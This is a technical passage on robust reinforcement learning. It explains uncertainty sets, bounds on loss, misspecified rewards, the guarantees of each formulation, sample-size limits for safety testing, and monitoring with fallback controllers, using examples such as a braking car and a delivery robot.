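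The cautious action earns less than its guaranteed 0.6 but still makes a small profit. The middle action, which soft-robust training with equal weights chose, now loses money. Each action's payoff changes linearly with p, at a rate of 2 for the cautious action, 8 for the middle one and 20 for the risky one. A policy's sensitivity to p near the edge of the set therefore matters as well as its worst value inside the set.

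A simple bound covers small departures. Suppose the true transition probabilities differ from those of some model in the set by a total variation distance of at most ε for every state and action. Each step then lowers the expected next value by at most ε times the range of values, so the return is below the floor by at most

γε/(1 − γ) × (range of values)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100. The extra loss is at most 9.9 when ε = 0.001. When ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, which guarantees very little because it covers almost the whole range.

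Harm can also rise sharply once conditions fall outside the range the designer planned for. In the braking example, a car that starts braking 100 metres from the wall stops just in time at 2 m/s². If the ice allows only 1.5 m/s², a quarter less than the designer assumed, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s, which is a serious crash.

It may be hard to tell whether a realistic change lies inside the uncertainty set. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a distributionally robust version of SAC on recorded data. They assume that the deployment dynamics lie within a KL ball around the nominal dynamics, which they estimate with a generative neural network. Under common perturbations, their agents earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary SAC.

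That result doesn't show that the perturbations lay inside the ball. If the nominal dynamics are nearly deterministic, even a slight change in a robot's mass can move the dynamics outside the ball, because the new next state had almost no probability under the nominal model.

### A reward that omits what matters

Suppose the cautious action in the startup problem also does 1 unit of harm to other people, which the reward leaves out. Its true value is −0.4 at p = 0.3, 0.2 at 0.6 and 0.8 at 0.9. The worst-case planner still computes a minimum return of 0.6. Adding more values of p wouldn't reveal the harm, because the planner would use the same incomplete reward for each.

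Robustness to changes in the dynamics can increase this kind of damage. For example, a delivery robot's reward might count parcels but ignore pedestrians who have to jump aside. A policy that is not robust may slow down or stop on a wet pavement, while a robust one keeps delivering at speed in more kinds of weather and so can disturb more people.

Much of the literature takes the reward as given. Cui and colleagues assume that it doesn't change between training and deployment, and Xu and colleagues limit their survey to problems with predefined human preferences. However, Ma and colleagues mention robust methods that infer several plausible rewards from human preferences and optimise the tail over them. This can help if at least one of these rewards penalises the omitted harm, but otherwise the worst case over them omits it too.

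A separate constraint also protects only against the harm it was written to prevent. The speed limit in Mountain Car, for example, doesn't stop the car from hitting an obstacle at low speed. Adding constraints is still useful because it forces the designer to list the harms, though some may be missed.

Test scores can also be misspecified. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found that SAC sometimes scored higher than other controllers on cart-pole because it dropped the pole sooner. Episodes ended at failure, and the score depended on their length. Videos showed SAC failing at a disturbance that PPO survived.

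### What each formulation guarantees

The table covers the expected return. Here, a ball is a set of models, and an ambiguity set is a set of distributions over models.

| Deployment | Soft-robust | Distributionally robust | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical model | The average return over many deployments, if models occur with the training weights ω. No floor for one deployment. | Ball: the computed floor, if the ball contains the model. Ambiguity set: a floor on the average only, if the set contains the true odds. | The equilibrium value, if training found an exact equilibrium and the opponent could reproduce the model. Otherwise, no floor. |
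| A rare model inside the set | No floor for this model. If returns have an upper limit, a high average limits how common bad models can be under ω. | Ball: the same floor, however rare the model. Ambiguity set: no floor for this model alone. | The same floor at an exact equilibrium. A learned opponent may have missed this model. |
| A model outside the set | None. | None in general. Close to a ball, the small-departure bound limits the extra loss. | None, unless the opponent's powers also happen to cover this model. |
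| An opponent that reacts | None, because ω doesn't respond to the policy. | Ball: the same floor, if the policy is stationary, the ball is rectangular and every reaction stays inside it. Ambiguity set: a floor on the average, if every reaction draws from a permitted distribution. | The equilibrium value against any opponent with the same powers, if the equilibrium is exact. Success against the training opponent gives no floor. |
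| A wrong reward | The average of the written reward, under the conditions above. Nothing about omitted harm. | The floor on the written reward, under the conditions above. Nothing about omitted harm, unless the set includes a reward that counts it. | The equilibrium value of the written reward, under the conditions above. Nothing about omitted harm. |

For neural-network policies, the floor in the third column is usually an estimate, and it can be too high even if the deployed model lies inside the ball.

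### Choosing the set

The set should reflect how the uncertainty arises. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) lists several ways earlier work describes it. Intervals suit separately measured probabilities. Linear inequalities can express relations between probabilities, such as a robot slipping at least as often on a wet floor as on a dry one. If one cause, such as temperature, affects many transitions, a factor model may describe the uncertainty better. Chance constraints have to hold only with a stated probability over models. With a required probability of 95%, the delivery robot would pass if the probability of polished floors were 3% and fail if it were 10%.

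Designers can use data to set the limits when the relevant events are common enough to measure. For rare events, they have to calculate how high the rate could be even if none were observed. If a robot completes 300 independent trips without slipping, its true slip rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 such trips. The trips also have to come from the conditions that the designer cares about, since trips made in July provide little evidence about slipping on ice.

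Engineers can fill these gaps with physical limits, such as the lowest friction of an icy road or the heaviest load a gripper can hold. Operating rules can make some of these limits more reliable. If the policy is safe only with loads below 2 kg, the robot can weigh each parcel and reject any that are 2 kg or more. The limit then depends on a working scale rather than a forecast of how heavy customers' parcels will be.

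### Testing with new kinds of disturbance

Testing should include new kinds of disturbance as well as stronger versions of those used in training. Glossop trained several cart-pole controllers and then disturbed the pole, the motor commands or the observations. The disturbances included random noise, a sudden lasting change, a brief shock and repeating waves. Two of the controllers had trained against learned opponents, one against a single opponent (RARL) and the other against a population (RAP).

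RARL scored highest when random noise affected the motor commands. When the commands changed suddenly and stayed changed, ordinary PPO did best, maintaining its performance up to a force of about 5 newtons, much more than the others could handle. Brief shocks to the observations had no effect on any controller, but all of them failed when a sawtooth wave was added to the observations. Testing only one kind of disturbance could therefore have been misleading. The study covers one simple task, with 25 runs per test from a single starting position, so its ranking may not apply elsewhere.

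The number of runs also limits what a test can show about safety. If a policy completes 25 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a violation. Each model needs its own runs, so testing 20 models takes at least 1,180, and more if the designer wants 95% confidence in all 20 results together. Testers should record violations separately from return and report the highest rate across models as well as the average.

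### Monitoring and fallback controllers

After deployment, a monitor can compare observations with the predictions of the models in the set. If the observations would be very unlikely under every model, the environment is probably no longer in the set.

In the startup problem, the monitor could raise an alarm if at most two of the first 20 ventures succeed. If p is 0.3, the alarm goes off about 3.5% of the time, and less often if p is 0.6 or 0.9. If p is 0.1, it goes off 68% of the time, so the monitor misses the problem in almost a third of cases. By the 20th venture, an agent that always takes the middle action has lost 24 on average. Such monitoring is therefore useful only if the system can survive the failures that reveal the change. Measuring the cause directly can be faster, as when a road-temperature sensor warns of ice before the first skid.

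An alarm must also trigger a response, such as handing control to a simpler, more cautious controller. Li and colleagues' method does something similar outside the invariant set, where its task policy copies the safety policy, but safety is no longer guaranteed there. To prevent a violation, the handover has to happen while the system is still inside the set. In the braking example, the cautious controller has to take over at least 100 metres from the wall, even if the road looks dry.

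The fallback needs its own tests, with every constraint active. Glossop tried a version of PPO with a safety layer that corrected actions likely to break a limit. The task limited both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the layer could handle only one constraint at a time. Correcting for one limit sometimes broke the other, and the controller failed even without disturbance.
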